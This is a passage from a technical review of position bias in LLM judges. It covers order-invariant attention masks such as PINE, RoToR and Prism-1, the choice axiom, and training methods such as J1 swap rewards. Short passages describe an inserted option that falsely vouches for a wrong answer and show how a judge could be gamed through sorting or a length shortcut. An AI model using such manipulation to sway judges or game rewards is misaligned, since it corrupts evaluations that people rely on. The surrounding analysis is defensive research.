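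Set-Based Prompting did worse in later tests. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) measured an average accuracy of 31.6% on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B with this method, compared with 65.5% for the ordinary prompt and 25% for guessing.

Training can recover much of the lost accuracy. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in the new format. Afterwards, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which wasn't in the training data, was higher than the share of questions the original model had got right in at least one of two orders. Training that only raised the probability of the right option made the model worse, while training that required a minimum gap between the right option and the strongest wrong one made it better. Part of the gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, because the comparison is with the model before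 training.

Set-LLM, which Egressy and Stühmer published in May 2025, gives the answers the same position numbers but drops the causal mask for the prompt. Every token in the prompt attends to every other, earlier or later, except that tokens from different answers can't attend to each other. Without this exception, the model would mix up the answers' contents. If one answer were "Paris is great" and the other "London is awful", the model would have no way to match "great" and "awful" to their cities, because the two words share a position number. Information can still pass between the answers indirectly, because the question's tokens attend to both answers and both answers attend to the question.

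A model needs training to work with such a different mask. Egressy and Stühmer used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, for one to four hours per test set on a single GPU. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data averaged 83.0% over all orders of the options but got only 64.5% of the questions right in every order. Set-LLM scored 84.1% on both measures. A majority vote over all the orders reached 85.3% but used up to 24 times as much computation. Across five models and four test sets, Set-LLM beat the majority vote in 16 of 20 comparisons.

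Set-LLM takes no longer to run than the original model at the same numerical precision. But computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and these errors grow from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer had to replace the usual 16-bit numbers with slower 32-bit ones to get identical outputs. They present LLM judges as a main use for Set-LLM but, like McIlroy-Young and colleagues, tested only multiple-choice questions.

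### Letting the answers attend to each other

PINE, the design of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, keeps the comparison between answers. It has these steps:

1. Each answer's tokens attend to all the other answers, wherever they are in the prompt. Within an answer, the model still reads from left to right.
2. While the model processes an answer, it numbers the positions as if that answer came last.
3. To arrange the other answers, the model measures how strongly it attends to each one when it ignores positions, and corrects for length. The answer with the most attention gets the closest position.
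4. The text after the answers, including the verdict, uses the same rule to arrange all of them.

The model repeats this separately for each attention head in every layer, without using the original order. Attention heads are attention calculations that run side by side within a layer. With only two answers, step 3 has only one possible result, so the attention scores matter only for the text after the answers.

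PINE needs no training, and its developers tested it on judging with RewardBench, where the gains were largest on the reasoning questions. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the nine judges. The averages in the fourth column are calculated from the two columns before it and aren't in the paper.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order, as reported | PINE |
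|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

The paper's main claim, a gain of 8 to 10 points on reasoning, comes from comparing the last two columns. But the figures for random order look too low. If the better answer comes first in a random half of the pairs, accuracy should be close to the average of the two fixed orders, yet for Llama 3 8B it is 8 points below. Compared with that average, PINE changes reasoning accuracy by −7 to +6 points. On the whole benchmark, the change is between −2.8 and +1.4 points for these six judges, so PINE removes the order effect but has little effect on overall accuracy.

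A judgment with PINE takes about twice as long as an ordinary one, although the researchers hadn't optimised their code. Judging each pair in both orders takes about as long as PINE and works with any model. Wang and colleagues compared PINE with averaging over the orders for two small judges. PINE was more accurate by 0.8 and 0.2 points on the whole benchmark and by 4.4 and 4.8 points on reasoning. It may be worth trying for a small open judge that checks maths or code, but two-order judging is easier for most other uses.

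The same experiments show how much an untrained judge depends on comparing the answers. Parallel Context Windows is an older method that isolates the answers and gives them shared positions, much as Set-Based Prompting does. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 61.7%, compared with 66.7% for PINE. With Qwen1.5 7B, it scored 55.2%, compared with 61.5% for PINE.

PINE's guarantee can fail when two answers get exactly the same attention score, because the original order can then influence the result. Yoon and colleagues found that with 30 documents, 42% had tied scores at 16-bit precision. Their design, RoToR, replaces the attention scores with one fixed sequence, such as alphabetical order, and rotates it so that each answer is last while the model processes it. If the sequence is A-B-C, the tokens of A attend to the answers in the order B-C-A and the tokens of B in the order C-A-B. The text after the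 answers always uses A-B-C.

RoToR needs no training either. It was 43% faster than PINE with 30 documents but only 10% faster with four options, so it would save little time on a pair of answers. Yoon and colleagues did not test judging. On MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, RoToR averaged 62.8% across the different orders, PINE 63.6% and the ordinary prompt 65.5%.

Some of that loss comes from options such as "none of the above", which refer to the rest of the list. Yoon and colleagues therefore also ran the ordinary model on each question and used the answer with the higher confidence score, after adding a bonus to the ordinary model's score. This raised the average to 65.7% but brought the order effect back. Accuracy was 68.5% in the original order and 65.1% in the reverse order, almost the same difference as without RoToR.

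### The choice axiom

An order-invariant judge can still change how it compares two answers when a third is added. For example, it might prefer X to Y, then prefer Y to X once a poor third answer is included. The order of the answers can't explain this reversal, but the verdict depends on something that should be irrelevant.

The choice axiom, which R. Duncan Luce introduced in 1959, rules this out. Adding an option must not change the relative odds of the others. If a judge gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it has to give X and Y 67% and 33% when Z is missing, because X must stay twice as likely as Y. In general, for any smaller group of answers that includes X:

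P(X in the full list) = P(X in the group) × P(the winner is in the group)

In the example, this is 0.60 = 0.667 × 0.90.

Luce proved that a judge that never gives an answer a probability of zero satisfies the axiom only if every answer has a weight v, and its probability is its share of the total weight:

P(X) = v(X) / (v(X) + v(Y) + v(Z) + …)

To prove this, choose any answer R as a reference and let v(X) be the odds of X against R when the judge compares only those two. By the axiom, these odds are the same in every list. The odds of X against Y are then v(X)/v(Y) in every list, and these ratios determine all the probabilities.

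Teng and colleagues add order invariance, so the weights can't depend on the order of the list either. The weight v(X) of an answer X can then depend only on the question and the answer. If s(X) is the logarithm of v(X), the log-odds of X against Y are s(X) − s(Y), which is the Bradley–Terry model with a score for each answer instead of each system. A judge that satisfies both conditions therefore can't produce circular verdicts.

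The axiom adds nothing to order invariance for a judge that compares only one pair of answers per question. It matters when the same answers appear in several comparisons or in lists of different lengths, as in best-of-N selection.

The axiom is not always reasonable. If X and Y each have a probability of 50%, adding an exact copy of Y lowers X to 33%, because the axiom then gives each of the three answers a third. The ranking stays correct, but the winner's probability is no longer a good measure of confidence. Best-of-N selection often produces near-copies, so it makes sense to merge them before judging.

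### Prism-1

Prism-1, released in October 2026, meets both conditions. Its prompt begins with the question and asks whether the following candidate is the correct answer. Each candidate has its own block, and all the blocks start at the same position. Tokens in a block attend to the question and to earlier tokens in the same block. This is the same arrangement as in Set-Based Prompting, except that no text follows the candidates, so no token attends to more than one of them.

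At the last token of each block, the program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and calculates a score:

s = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Suppose "yes" gets 80% and "no" 20% for X, while "yes" gets 60% and "no" 40% for Y. The odds are 4 for X and 1.5 for Y, so X gets a probability of 4/5.5, or 73%, and Y gets 27%. If we add a third candidate with odds of 1, X falls to 62% and Y to 23%, but the odds of X against Y are still 8 to 3.

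Teng and colleagues trained Prism-1 and several alternatives on the same 9,100 questions and tested them on 2,521 others with 2 to 20 options each. The standard prompt lists the options under letters, in random order during training. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, in that order.

| Method | Accuracy | Right in both of two orders | Choices changed by a shuffle | Choices an added option could redirect |
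|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 80.4%, 77.9% | 77.8%, 74.3% | 7.1%, 7.4% | 11.7%, 11.6% |
| Standard prompt, averaged over all rotations | 81.0%, 77.9% | 80.5%, 76.6% | 2.3%, 3.0% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Standard prompt, options sorted A–Z | 81.1%, 78.7% | 78.1%, 74.4% (A–Z and Z–A) | 0%, 0% | 7.6%, 6.2% |
| Set-Based Prompting, untrained | 48.1%, 50.9% | 48.1%, 50.9% | 0%, 0% | 34.1%, 28.6% |
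| Set-LLM | 75.5%, 72.1% | 75.5%, 72.1% | 0%, 0% | 11.2%, 15.7% |
| Prism-1 | 79.5%, 78.0% | 79.5%, 78.0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The last column shows how often at least one of ten irrelevant options, when added to the list, made the model switch from one of the original options to another. Prism-1's accuracy was within a point of the standard prompt's, a difference that chance could explain. Prism-1 did better when a choice counted only if it was right in both orders. Averaging over all rotations was about as accurate as Prism-1 but needed up to 20 passes per question instead of one. With 20 options, Prism-1 took 58 milliseconds per decision and the standard prompt took 60.

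The result for Set-LLM needs some caution because Teng and colleagues had to rebuild Set-LLM themselves. Their version resumes the position numbers after the longest option, while the published pseudocode counts the combined length of all the options.

Isolating the options also protects against manipulation. When an added option claimed that a particular wrong answer was correct, Gemma followed the claim on 23% of questions with the standard prompt and on 55% with Set-Based Prompting. Prism-1 never did, because the text of one option can't affect another's score. In a judging task, this would stop an answer from winning by discrediting its rivals, though an answer could still praise itself.

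Most of these tasks involved choosing an option, such as the intent behind a customer's message or the topic of a post. Only about 100 of the 2,521 questions asked which response was preferable, and about 100 others asked which of two headlines had drawn more clicks. On the headline questions, the standard prompt was 11 and 6 points more accurate than Prism-1 in the original order. But swapping the headlines changed 22% and 30% of the standard prompt's choices, and its lead disappeared when a choice had to be right in both orders. On JevBench, the only set without related training questions, Prism-1 was 3.6 and 4.1 points behind the standard prompt, so it may also be less accurate on other new kinds of answers.

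### Does a judge need to compare answers directly?

A model that encodes each answer independently is unaffected by their order, but it can't represent interactions between their words. It therefore can't detect that two answers disagree on a date and check which one is right. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026), which uses almost the same mask as Prism-1, describes this trade-off.

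Teng and colleagues tried three ways to restore comparison between the options, but none made the models much better at choosing among them. Letting the options attend to each other freely lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for Gemma and 2.9 for Qwen. A narrower channel between the blocks made almost no difference, and the model learned to keep it nearly closed. An extra layer that compared the finished options raised accuracy by 0.9 and 0.7 points.

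Judging, however, may require attention between the candidates. In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B pick the best of four candidate answers. To save time, the software reused the calculations from when each candidate was written, so the candidates' tokens did not attend to one another in the usual way. On MMLU, with independently written candidates, the judge made the same choice as it did without reuse in only 26% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. After a separate test that blocked attention between the candidates, Liang and colleagues concluded that a judge needs this attention to reproduce its normal choices.

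Different choices are not necessarily worse, since the normal choices depended on the order of the candidates and are therefore a poor standard. The judge also had to give a final answer to each question. With the reused calculations, the accuracy of these answers rose from 49% to 61% on MMLU but fell from 67% to 20% on school maths. Together with the RewardBench results for PINE, the experiment shows that isolating the answers can seriously disrupt a judge that hasn't been trained for it. No one has tested whether a trained Prism-1 would judge long answers as well as a model that compares them.

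### Sorting the answers

Sorting the answers alphabetically before judging them gives the same verdict for every order with much less computation. It works with any model, including closed ones, and takes one call. But the judge is still biased toward certain slots, and alphabetical order determines which answers get them. When Teng and colleagues sorted the options from Z to A, 7.2% and 8.5% of the trained models' choices changed, about as many as a shuffle changes without sorting. Sorting doesn't satisfy the choice axiom either, because a new option can move the others to different slots.

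An audit that swaps the answers before the sorting step will find no flips at all, so it has to swap them afterwards.

Alphabetical order can be worse than random order when comparing systems. If one system often starts with "Absolutely" and another with "The", the first system's answer will come first in most pairs, and the judge's position bias becomes a bias for or against that system. A developer who knows the rule could exploit it. A safer way to get repeatable verdicts is to hash the question together with each answer's text and sort the answers by hash. The order is then unrelated to the opening words and practically random across questions, though each verdict still depends on one arbitrary order.

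### What these designs need in practice

All designs that change the mask or the position numbers require access to the model's weights and the code that runs it. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used three small open models for this reason. The strongest judges of 2026 are closed models, so their users can't apply these methods.

Prism-1's scoring is a partial exception, because each block gives exactly the same result as an ordinary prompt that contains the question and one answer. The shared pass only avoids processing the question again. A closed model that returns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can therefore score the answers in separate calls, which amounts to pointwise judging. Without training, this works only if the prompt repeats the question after each answer. With the question repeated, accuracy on the researchers' validation questions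 was 69.9% for Gemma and 63.3% for Qwen, compared with 75.9% and 66.2% for the untrained standard prompt.

The software that runs open models needs checking. Teng and colleagues found that a common attention routine for Gemma 4 did not apply the causal mask correctly in their setup, so adding a token at the end changed the results for earlier tokens. Two tests catch such errors. The first is to swap the answers and check that the raw scores stay the same, apart from rounding. The second, for Prism-1 only, is to check that each score matches the one from a prompt that contains only that answer.

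The answers must be interchangeable. If one contains a phrase like "unlike the previous answer", swapping the answers changes what that phrase means, and a mask cannot prevent this.

Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict normally refer to "Answer A" and "Answer B", but assigning those letters by position puts the order back into the prompt. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options improved accuracy but removed the guarantee of order invariance. To keep that guarantee, the judge would have to quote the answers or use labels that depend only on their text. If it preferred certain labels, though, it would favor some answers for a reason as arbitrary as alphabetical order.

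Rounding errors also matter more when the judge writes out its reasoning. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the judge writes, and everything after it may change too. Random sampling has the same effect, so the judge has to write with sampling switched off.

Prism-1 can't write a comparison because it never processes two answers together. Set-Based Prompting and PINE can, because the text after the answers attends to all of them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step on part of MMLU, and it improved accuracy moderately with both Set-Based Prompting and the ordinary prompt. They ran this test only once, and it did not involve judging.

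## Training a judge to give the same verdict in every order

Training can weaken the order effect without changing the attention mask or the position numbers. The judge still compares the answers directly, can explain its verdict and runs on standard software. However, training does not guarantee that the judge will ignore the order.

### Swap augmentation

The simplest method changes only the training data. Every pair of answers appears in both orders, with the label changed to match. If answer X is better, the label is A when X comes first and B when X comes second.

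Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, introduced this method for LLM judges and called it swap augmentation. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on judgments in which GPT-4 scored two answers and explained its scores. To swap an example, they exchanged the two answers, their scores, and the numbers "1" and "2" in GPT-4's explanation.

For a judge that replies with one letter, training on a pair in which X is better minimises this loss:

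loss = −ln P(A when X comes first) − ln P(B when Y comes first)

A judge that always gives A a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41. One that always gives A 50% has a loss of 1.39, the lowest it can reach without reading the answers, so a fixed preference for a slot never lowers the loss.

The table shows results for several versions of the judge on pairs that weren't in the training data.

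| Model and training data | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Lean to first slot | Lean to second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 3,500 examples | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| 7B, 3,500 examples with swap augmentation | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| 7B, 10,000 examples | 78.9% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |
| 7B, 100,000 examples | 83.7% | 82.6% | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| 33B, 3,500 examples | 85.4% | 85.2% | 9.3% | 5.5% |

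Swap augmentation raised consistency by 5 points but agreement with GPT-4 by less than 1. Training on 10,000 examples instead of 3,500 raised consistency by about as much and agreement by 3 points. Using a larger model helped most. But extra examples require more judgments from GPT-4, while swapped copies only add training time.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 7B version that explained its choice before scoring. It was hardly more consistent (74.4% versus 73.5%), but when swapping the answers changed its verdict, it favored the first and second positions more evenly.

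A trained judge can become more consistent than its teacher. The 33B version, which combined swap augmentation with training on reference answers, gave the same verdict in both orders on 91.4% of pairs, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. A likely reason is that swapping removes the link between GPT-4's mistakes and the order of the answers. If GPT-4 preferred X only because X came first, the label is wrong, but X is in the second slot in the swapped copy and is still labeled the winner, so the student can't learn a preference for the first slot from these two examples.

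### Why some flips remain

Teng and colleagues trained two models on randomly ordered options to compare with their order-invariant Prism-1. They measured how many choices changed after shuffling the options once.

| Training | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| One epoch | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| Three epochs | 5.6% | 6.0% |

They call this a plateau, although the rate was still falling slightly and longer training might lower it further. Most of the improvement came in the first epoch. After three epochs, moving the options while each kept its letter still changed 8.4% and 6.8% of the choices, so new preferences for particular letters don't explain the remaining flips.

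The loss function explains part of the problem. If a judge gives the better answer a probability of 90% in one order and 40% in the other, the loss summed over both orders is 1.02. It would fall to 0.86 if the judge gave 65% both times. If the probabilities are 52% and 48%, the verdict still flips, but the loss is 1.388, compared with 1.386 for a judge that gives 50% in both orders. Training therefore reduces large order effects but does little to reduce small ones, although a small effect is enough to flip a near-tie.

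### A reward for being right in both orders

Reinforcement learning can target flips directly, because the reward can depend on the verdicts in both orders. Suppose X is the better answer and Y is the longer one. The table compares three reward rules. Each cell gives the reward for the prompt with X first, then for the prompt with Y first.

| Verdicts (X first, Y first) | What the judge chose | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward for agreement alone | Reward only if both are correct |
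|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | X twice | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A, A | the first slot twice | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B, B | the second slot twice | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B, A | Y twice | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A judge that always prefers the longer answer produces the last row. A reward for agreement alone would give this judge the maximum score on every pair, so training would not correct its bias. The reward must also require correctness.

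Rewarding each correct verdict separately has a different weakness. On a near-tie where the judge can't tell which answer is better, choosing the same answer in both orders earns an average of 0.5 per verdict, because the choice is right half the time. Choosing the first slot in both orders also earns 0.5, because exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so the reward doesn't discourage a preference for a slot. If both verdicts must be correct to earn the reward, choosing the same answer in both orders still earns an average of 0.5, a coin toss for each verdict earns 0.25, and choosing the same slot in both orders earns nothing.

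This stricter rule doesn't favour good reasons over arbitrary ones, though. On the same near-ties, always choosing the longer answer would also earn 0.5. A judge could lower its flip rate by replacing its preference for a slot with a preference for length.

### J1

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the stricter rule in *J1* to train Llama 3.1 8B as a judge that reasons before it decides. The rule requires pairs with a known winner, so they created 22,000. For maths problems, the worse answer reached a wrong result. For 17,000 everyday requests, a model produced the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version, so the answer was plausible but addressed the wrong question. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch so that the program could compare the verdicts.

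The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the judge write several replies to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four replies earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. When all replies earn the same reward, the judge learns nothing from comparing them. This can happen on the pairs where the judge most needs training, because a judge that always picks the first slot earns 0 every time.

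The table shows the 8B judge's results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The last two columns follow from the judge's accuracy in each order.

| Training | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| Each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
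| Both orders, reward only if both are correct | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Showing each pair in both orders hardly improved on showing it once in random order, but the stricter reward cut the share of pairs judged correctly in only one order by 10.6 points. The share judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share judged wrongly in both rose by 5.8. The reward therefore made the judge more consistent but not more accurate, as average accuracy over the two orders went from 58.8% to 58.3%.

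The stricter reward didn't remove the preference for a slot either. On JudgeBench, the judge trained with it was right on 52.3% of pairs in one order and 64.6% in the other. Size again mattered more than the training rule. A 70B version that saw both orders but was trained without the stricter reward flipped on 21.9% of the PPE pairs, compared with 28.7% for the 8B judge trained with it.

Flip rates alone are misleading. EvalPlanner 8B, an earlier judge based on the same model as the J1 judge but trained differently, flipped on only 25.7% of the PPE pairs. But it was right in both orders on just 37.3%, compared with 43.9% for the J1 judge.

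### Pairwise or pointwise training

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, which gives each answer a score from 0 to 10. The judge received a reward of 1 if it gave the better answer in a pair the higher score, so training didn't require human scores.

The pointwise judge is better by the paper's main measure, which counts both pairwise flips and pointwise ties as errors, even though one of the two verdicts in a flip is right. Two-order judging usually treats a flip as a tie, so it is fairer to count both as half right. The pairwise 8B judge in the table was trained with the stricter reward, while the 70B judge was trained on the data in both orders but without that reward.

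| Benchmark and size | Pairwise, right in both orders | Pointwise, better answer scores higher | Pairwise, flips count half | Pointwise, ties count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8B | 43.9% | 53.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 45.4% | 57.7% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

Most of the pointwise judge's lead disappears, and at 70B the pairwise judge is slightly ahead. The pointwise version is still attractive when the judge is small or the list of answers is long. Ties occurred in 8% to 17% of pairs, less often than flips, and averaging the scores from several replies made ties rarer.

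### Training data with built-in traps

If longer answers are better in 60% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one gets an average reward of 0.6 per verdict, even under the stricter reward. To discourage such shortcuts, the training data has to contain pairs in which they fail.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built such data for 12 biases. For style biases, GPT-4o wrote bad answers that contained subtle errors but looked attractive, for example by being long or citing authorities. For position bias, the researchers changed only the order of the answers. GPT-4o then checked whether the original winner was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new examples.

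They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a small set of judgments with reasoning written by GPT-4o, then applied GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, with a penalty of 0.5 for a reply in the wrong format. It had no term for consistency, so any improvement in consistency had to come from the data.

The second column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the researchers added a misleading cue or swapped the answers. The benchmark columns count a pair only if the judge was right in both orders.

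| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct verdicts overturned | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% | 59.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Ordinary and biased pairs | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |

Adding the biased pairs to the training data halved the share of overturned verdicts, but this figure pools all 12 biases, and only 500 of the 4,504 test cases concern position. The benchmark columns are better evidence about order. In those columns, the gain came from ordinary training, and adding the biased pairs lowered all four results slightly.

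The judge may also have learned to penalize the cues. After training, it was right on 77.4% of the pairs with a misleading cue but on only 72.1% of the original ones. A judge that penalizes length would do well on pairs where the longer answer is worse and badly on pairs where it is better. Biased pairs should therefore remain a minority of the training data. Zhou and colleagues got the fewest overturned verdicts with one biased pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, the result on RMB fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

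### FairJudge

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge in three stages. The judge first learns from model judgments with explicit criteria, then learns to prefer sound judgments over ones that depend on order, length or formatting, and finally trains on pointwise and pairwise judging together.

The middle stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs a good judgment y⁺ and a bad one y⁻ for the same prompt:

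loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is a judgment's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under a fixed reference model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model reacts. The loss falls when the good judgment gains more probability than the bad one.

The last stage uses GRPO with what the paper calls a consistency reward. The formula compares each of the judge's replies with reference scores, not with its other verdicts. If the reference scores are 8 for X and 6 for Y, choosing X in a pairwise prompt gets a reward of 2, and scoring X at 7 in a pointwise prompt gets a reward of 1, because the score is off by one point. A judge that gets everything right will be consistent, but the formula adds no reward for consistency itself.

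After training, the 8B FairJudge model's pointwise and pairwise verdicts agreed on 65.5% of pairs, up from 60.6% for its base model. Yang and colleagues don't report how often its verdicts flip when the answers are swapped. FairJudge may well be less sensitive to order than its base model, but anyone who wants to use it for that reason would need to run the audit first.

### A separate model that looks for bias

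Closed models usually can't be retrained this way, so Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, train a second model instead. This detector works as follows:

1. The judge compares the answers as usual.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict and the judge's name. It writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased.
3. If the detector finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
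4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the detector finds no bias or the program reaches a fixed limit.

The detectors have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on 1,670 analyses by a stronger reasoning model. The training examples covered bias from length, position, emotional tone and false claims about what most people prefer. For position, the researchers swapped the answers and labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right before the swap and wrong after it.

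With the 8B detector, eight judges' accuracy rose by an average of 18.5% and their consistency by 10.9%. These averages pool all four biases. Length misled the judges on 31.3% of the examples and position on only 12.9%, so the averages are weak evidence about the detector's effect on order bias.

Position bias is also hard for a detector to catch. A detector can find a very long answer or a claim about majority opinion in the prompt, but it can't tell from a pair of answers whether they have been swapped. It is given only one order, so it has to predict what the judge would have decided in the other, or judge the pair itself. Calling the judge again with the answers swapped shows directly whether its verdict changes. A detector is more useful for biases that swapping can't expose, or when a call to a small model costs much less than a second verdict from the judge.

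### New tasks and longer lists

A judge trained to be consistent on one kind of data may not be consistent on another. JudgeLM 7B, trained with swap augmentation, gave the same verdict in both orders on 83.6% of its own validation pairs. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 500 newer pairs with human labels. It was right on 51.6% when the better answer came first, but 31.5% of those correct verdicts became wrong after the swap, so it was right in both orders on only about 35% of pairs. Qwen2.5-7B, which had no special training as a judge, was right in both orders on 60%. JudgeLM started from an older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training, but a judge from 2023 is a poor choice even if its training data was carefully balanced.

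Results for the models that Teng and colleagues trained on shuffled options are more encouraging. On JevBench, which had no related training questions, one shuffle changed 5.6% and 7.3% of their choices after one epoch, close to the averages over all test sets. These estimates are rough because JevBench has only 139 questions. But order strongly affected the same models' choices on the headline questions, even though the training data included similar questions. How close the options are may therefore matter more than whether the task is new.

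Longer lists did not always cause more flips. On two test sets with 20 options each, one shuffle changed 3% to 5% of choices among customer intents and 9% to 10% among newsgroup topics. But testing a single shuffle understates the problem. Over all five test sets, the two models answered 80.4% and 77.9% of questions correctly in the original order, but answered 74.9% and 69.6% correctly in every rotation. These options were mostly short, so lists of full answers could be harder.

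A judge also earns the stricter reward less often on lists. If it is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right in both orders of a pair 64% of the time, but it is right in all five rotations of a five-answer list only 33% of the time. Most groups of replies would then contain few rewards to learn from. Drawing two random orders of each list would keep the reward as frequent as for pairs but would check fewer orders.

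### When training is worth more than a second call

Judging each pair a second time with the answers swapped removes the order effect from the combined verdict. Training only reduces the effect, so it is worth the effort mainly when it also makes the judge more accurate. J1 training raised the 70B judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness, measured in a single order, from 65.7% to 72.9%, a much larger gain than judging in both orders usually gives.

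Saving the cost of a second call with the answers swapped is rarely enough reason to train a judge. Zhu and colleagues paid about $4,000 in 2023 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments to use as training data. The same amount would buy some 550,000 second calls at the October 2026 price of Claude Sonnet 5.5. A second call to a small open judge is much cheaper, so it would take even more verdicts to recover the cost of training. Cost can justify training if labelled pairs already exist, because only the training run has to be paid for. The models of Teng and colleagues needed 50 to 85 minutes per epoch on one GPU.

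Training makes most sense for a small judge that runs on private hardware, has a fixed task and must decide quickly or millions of times, such as when it supplies rewards for another model. Randomizing the order of answers during training is enough to start with, since it did almost as well on PPE Correctness as showing the judge both orders. If the verdict still often changes with the order, the stricter reward is worth trying, provided the developer also tracks how many pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders.

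For most other evaluations, switching to a newer model is easier than training a judge. Several general-purpose judges from 2026 hardly react to order, even without such training by the user. If individual verdicts matter, even a trained judge should judge each pair in both orders. Training then reduces the number of contradictions to resolve.

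## Checking that an order-robust judge is also right

A judge must do more than give the same verdict in both orders. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the judge's verdicts on single pairs should match human verdicts, the ranking built from them should put the systems in the right order, or a rerun should give the same result. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own test.

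### Agreement with people on single pairs

A small order effect is weak evidence that a judge agrees with people. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench. GPT-5.4-mini hardly favoured either slot, with a first-slot win rate within 1.3 points of 50%, but it had the lowest agreement with people, at 78.8%. DeepSeek V3.2's first-slot win rate was 9.4 points from 50%, the third-largest gap, but it agreed with people on 84.5% of pairs, close to the best result of 85.1%.

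These percentages leave out the pairs that people called ties. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects agreement for chance and is only 0.51 for the best judge. They attribute the large gap between the two measures to chance, but chance agreement would have to be 69% to explain it. Kappa apparently includes the ties, which probably explain much of the gap.

Exact agreement with people can make a judge look worse than it is, because it counts as a disagreement any pair where only one of them calls a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas with AI agents, two LLM judges compared 150 pairs in both orders, and one win each counted as a tie. The judges matched the human verdict exactly on 64% and 65% of the pairs and picked the opposite winner on only 10% and 7%. The other disagreements involved a tie. Two people matched each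 other exactly on only 44%. An agreement figure should therefore come with separate counts of matching winners, opposite winners and ties.

Judges that ignore order can still react to other irrelevant features. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol hardly reacted to order, but its excess flip rate averaged 11.3 points over all the bias tests, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, which reacted strongly to order. All five LLM judges from 2026 also switched away from the better answer too often when the researchers padded it with extra text. Asking in both orders can't correct this, because the padding is present in both.

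### Nine strategies compared

Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies for getting verdicts from a judge, including a plain baseline prompt. Five judges from 2024 and 2025 judged 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look attractive, and 375 built to expose particular biases.

Two strategies in the main results ran the judge on both answer orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. One did only this, while the other also gave the judge a scoring rubric and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows percent agreement with the human labels.

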